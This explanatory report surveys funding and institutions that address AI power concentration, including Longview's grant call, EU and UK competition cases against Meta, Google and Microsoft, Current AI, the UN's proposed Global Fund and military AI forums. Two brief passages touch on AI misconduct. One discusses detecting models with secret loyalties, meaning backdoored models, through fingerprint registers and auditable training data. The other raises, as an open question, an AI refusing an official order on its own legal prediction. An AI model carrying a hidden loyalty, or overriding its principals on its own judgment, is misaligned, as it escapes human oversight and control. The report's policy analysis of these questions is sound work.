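In 2026 a second funder, Longview Philanthropy, sought proposals on political control. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* addresses the possibility that AI lets a small group gain "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Typical grants will be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Applications closed on 2 July 2026. Longview did not set a total budget in the call.

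Longview listed twelve areas, some of them technical. To find AI systems with secret loyalties, for example, researchers could compute a digital fingerprint of a model's files and compare it with an independent register. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the model. The comparison would not detect a loyalty that was already there when the developer registered the model, so Longview also wants records of training data that outsiders can audit. It warned applicants that a government could misuse such checks to control how companies train their models.

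Longview also wants people to work on AI that follows the law. An AI system might receive an official order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later, and Longview treats what the system should do then as an open question. If the system obeys, it may help with an unlawful seizure of power, but if it refuses, it is putting its own prediction in place of a judge's ruling.

One of the twelve areas is partly about national advantage. Longview wants research on building more computing power in allied democracies, so that no single country holds it all and the group stays well ahead of authoritarian rivals. A Chinese diplomat would probably describe this as concentrating power, because the allies would keep their lead over everyone else.

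Humanity AI, a much larger fund, covers the subject only in part. Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched it in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. In May 2026 they announced $18 million in funding, with a first $8 million for twelve organisations (Almeida, 2026, *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*). The grant-search service Granted AI lists $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology to defend civil liberties, and the same sum for the Distributed AI Research Institute to build "grassroots knowledge and power". Other grants support work on accountability for AI's effects on labour and the climate.

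Few research groups study political control, and most of them are new. One of them, Forethought, published the main work on AI-enabled coups in 2025. Longview Philanthropy judged that too few people work on the problem directly, and included training programmes among its twelve areas. No known government body has the job of studying political control in the way that the safety institutes study weapons and cyberattacks.

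### Competition authorities

Market power has much stronger institutional backing. On 23 July 2024 the American, British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI. They warned that a few companies might control the chips, data and expertise that others need, that large technology companies might extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships with AI developers might weaken competition. The authorities promised to watch for these problems, but the statement gave them no new money or powers.

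The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU had all accepted the Bletchley Declaration and the Hiroshima Code, neither of which names market power. The joint statement shows that officials in all three knew about the risk and were willing to put it in writing. It was also easier to agree on, because competition is the authorities' ordinary work and they did not need the consent of governments with other priorities.

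Enforcement has since reached AI, most directly in the EU. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta, which owns WhatsApp, to restore free access to the service for rival AI chatbots until June 2029 or the end of the investigation (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Regulators had feared that Meta's new terms for business customers would leave its own chatbot as the only AI assistant on WhatsApp. Meta had then offered to let rivals in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to survive. If Meta disobeys the order, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue.

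Antitrust investigations of technology companies have often taken years, and critics complained that rivals had disappeared by the time regulators acted. The Commission therefore issued a temporary order before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. In the full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out (summarised in MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

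Meta said it would appeal, objecting that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. The objection is fair, because although the order limits Meta's power over one route to customers, it may also help another leading AI company grow.

The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had three relevant cases open in October 2026:

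- *Microsoft*. The CMA proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow it to set rules for the company's conduct. The case includes bundling and rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, as the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets out.
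- *Google*. The CMA wants AI assistants to appear on the screens where people choose a default search service. Google objects. The search company DuckDuckGo complained that the proposed way of allocating places could favour large AI apps, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026).
- *Meta*. The CMA is investigating terms that could let Meta collect content from businesses' and publishers' websites and use it for AI features. Bot Mutiny's *UK CMA Opens Investigation Into Meta's Commercial Terms* (2026) notes that there is no finding yet on whether Meta broke the law.

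In the United States, a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant. The ruling came in a case about internet search that the Justice Department had brought in 2020, well before generative AI was a commercial product.

These cases concern how AI reaches customers and the content companies use to build it, not the near-monopolies in chips and chip-making machines. The warning about partnerships has led to little in Britain, where the CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under merger law.

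Enforcement can also strain diplomatic relations. In July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its law on large online platforms, despite the prospect of new American tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The fine concerns platform power in general, so it is weak evidence of action on AI, but it suggests why a government might hesitate to act against another country's AI companies.

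### The public-interest foundation launched in Paris

France and its partners launched the non-profit Current AI at the Paris summit. Its launch announcement of 11 February, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described it as a $400 million investment. The partners planned to widen access to good datasets and fund open-source tools.

By July 2026, commitments to Current AI had passed $400 million, including €100 million from the French government, and it was aiming for $2.5 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that the initiative had only just started to spend, almost a year and a half after its launch.

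Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a free public alternative to the big companies' models, comparable to the World Wide Web. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who wants to identify a dying plant and speaks a language that today's AI handles badly. Helping her would widen access to AI, but the public alternative would limit the big companies' market power only if it were good enough for many of their paying customers to switch and did not depend on their chips and cloud services.

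Google is among the funders. This could mean that it supports public-interest AI even if that somewhat hurts its own interests, or that it doesn't expect the project to threaten its business. There has been too little spending so far to tell.

### The Global Fund on AI

The UN's proposed fund has a much larger target but no known funding. Negotiators had already dropped its $100 million starting sum from the Global Digital Compact. In the final text, quoted in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, states asked the Secretary-General only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for helping countries build their AI capacity.

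António Guterres delivered those options in 2025, and all of them are voluntary. They include bonds that would raise money early against donors' later pledges, debt relief for countries that agree to spend the savings on AI capacity, and contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

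In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, thirty times the sum in the early drafts, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He pointed out in the speech, published by the United Nations, that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Nine months later the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December.

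The fund addresses national advantage by supporting countries that have fallen behind. It would not reduce the leading countries' advantage, and might make the others more dependent on the leaders' companies. McNeil faults the UN's scientific panel for supporting such a fund without recommending any reform that would redistribute control over computing power, data and models.

Countries could respond more directly to national advantage by pooling computing power and expertise. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, recommends that they form "compute coalitions" to depend less on the United States and China. Its examples include the EU's plan for AI infrastructure, Brazil's support for 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that prices its services in local currencies. Chatham House doubts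 that the UN, which cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, could do more than help such groups work together.

### How the sums compare

| Initiative | Sum | Began | State in 2026 | Sense of concentration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | Up to $4 million | 2024 | Money allocated to 13 projects | Market power and political control | Mostly limits |
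| Longview Philanthropy grants | No known total | 2026 | Closed to applications on 2 July | Political control, with some national advantage | Mostly limits |
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged over five years | October 2025 | $18 million announced in May, with a first $8 million for twelve organisations | Only partly about concentration | Mixed |
| Competition authorities | No separate figure for AI | Joint statement, July 2024 | Cases open in the EU and the UK | Market power | Limits |
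| Current AI | Over $400 million committed | February 2025 | Spending just begun in July | Market power | Mostly widens access |
| Global Fund on AI | $3 billion target | Proposed by the UN's expert body in 2024 | Still a proposal | National advantage | Widens access |

Current AI's commitments are a hundred times the maximum the Future of Life Institute offered. The British safety institute's one-year budget of £66 million is also far larger than any known fund for limiting concentration.

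However, comparing sums understates the efforts to limit concentration. A competition authority needs only a small team of lawyers and economists to issue an order that could affect a whole market, and the WhatsApp order may well do more to limit market power than $4 million in grants. No authority has a comparable legal power over political control, so nothing similar makes up for the small sums there.

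### Military AI

Military AI had its own forums before most of the declarations existed. An expert group has met in Geneva since 2017, under a UN convention on conventional arms, to discuss autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in The Hague in 2023. In December 2024, three months after world leaders adopted the Compact, whose AI commitments cover only civilian uses, the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI and international peace and security.

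Some international mandates name military AI, but they have produced few limits. The Geneva group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. REAIM texts are voluntary. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a plan of action, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the outcome document.

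In 2023, Guterres asked states to agree a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Five weeks before the end of 2026, he was still calling for a ban. He had also raised the subject in July at the Global Dialogue, although its discussions must stay within the civilian domain. *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, and described "killer robots" as already the norm there.

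In November Guterres warned that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, allAfrica reported. It is hard to see where governments would discuss who controls military AI, because the Geneva group discusses what autonomous weapons may do, and the Dialogue can discuss concentration but not weapons. Longview Philanthropy, a private donor, wants research on part of this question, which is how to design chains of command for networks of autonomous weapons so that one person cannot control them all.

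States have also kept the two subjects apart in their newest text. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. There was no consensus this time, and the draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

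Loss of control, which the UN's negotiated texts do not name as a risk, also reached the Security Council. On 23 September 2026, ministers held the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Kratsios replied that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The meeting was a briefing, so it put the risk on the Council's agenda but provided no budget or staff.

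### Jobs and the environment

The International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and trade unions all vote, has existed since 1919. In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, it published a global estimate of how generative AI could affect jobs, and it later set up an observatory on AI and work. National labour ministries and statistical offices also already track jobs and wages. The British government's promise of £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs adds to this existing system.

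This system is less suited to the political side of the problem. Longview Philanthropy describes a state that gets most of its income from AI and no longer depends on taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers would have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. A labour ministry can retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, but retraining would not restore their bargaining power if there is little work left for people to do.

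A newer body, the Coalition for Sustainable AI, addresses AI's environmental impact. France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU launched it at the Paris summit with more than 90 partners, including technology companies and governments. It is voluntary and has no known budget of its own. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI.

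The Paris signatories named AI's energy use in their statement, and the coalition appeared at the same summit. The host's priorities probably explain both, as with the British institute and Bletchley. The UN Environment Programme dates from 1972 and the ITU from the nineteenth century, so the coalition could borrow their staff and contacts, and nobody had to persuade governments to create a new agency for a new subject.

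### Did leaving a risk out make a difference?

Omitting a risk from a declaration might deprive work on that risk of money, lead governments to address it in another forum, or change nothing because they would have acted the same way had it been included.

| Risk | Best-supported effect of omission | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | None: authorities used laws they already had | Spending on AI cases |
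| National advantage | Unclear: governments mostly discuss access instead | Any money for limiting a lead |
| Political control | Possibly starved | Longview's total; any government spending |
| Military AI | Discussed in other forums | Spending on making military AI safe |
| Jobs | None | The ILO's and labour ministries' spending on AI |
| Environment | None, or very little | The coalition's budget |

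Military AI is the best example of an omitted risk that another forum handles, though it was already being discussed there. The Geneva talks began two years before the OECD adopted its Principles, so diplomats writing about civilian AI could leave weapons to their colleagues at those talks. The exclusion still had a drawback, because the UN's scientific panel has more freedom than the Geneva talks but is not allowed to study military AI.

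Political control is the only omitted risk that seems to lack both money and institutions. No declaration names it, no known public body is assigned to work on it, and the donors' grants are tiny by the standards of AI. But these facts do not show that the omission caused the shortage. Detailed research on the subject is recent, and even if a declaration had mentioned it, a ministry might hesitate to commission a study of AI-enabled coups because its own government could be among the possible perpetrators.

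The history of the Global Fund also suggests that naming a risk is not enough to attract money. All three UN texts of 2024 name unequal access, and hardly any government objects to the subject. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Yet the fund was still only a proposal that November. Competition authorities, meanwhile, acted on market power, which most declarations omit. Having an existing institution with legal powers and a regular budget seems to have mattered more than being mentioned in a declaration.

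A mention in a declaration could still matter more for political control than it did for market power, because no older institution deals with it. The most recent opportunity was an AI safety summit that Barbados hosted with the UN on 23 November 2026. At the summit, Guterres said that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that only governments willing to regulate could rein in the concentration of power. She also wanted buyers to have a "kill switch", a right to cut off a company's models in an emergency. That right would protect a small country from a dangerous system, but it would not help if a supplier threatened to withdraw a useful one.

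The summit ended with a call for states to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these measures into practice. None of these items addresses who holds power.
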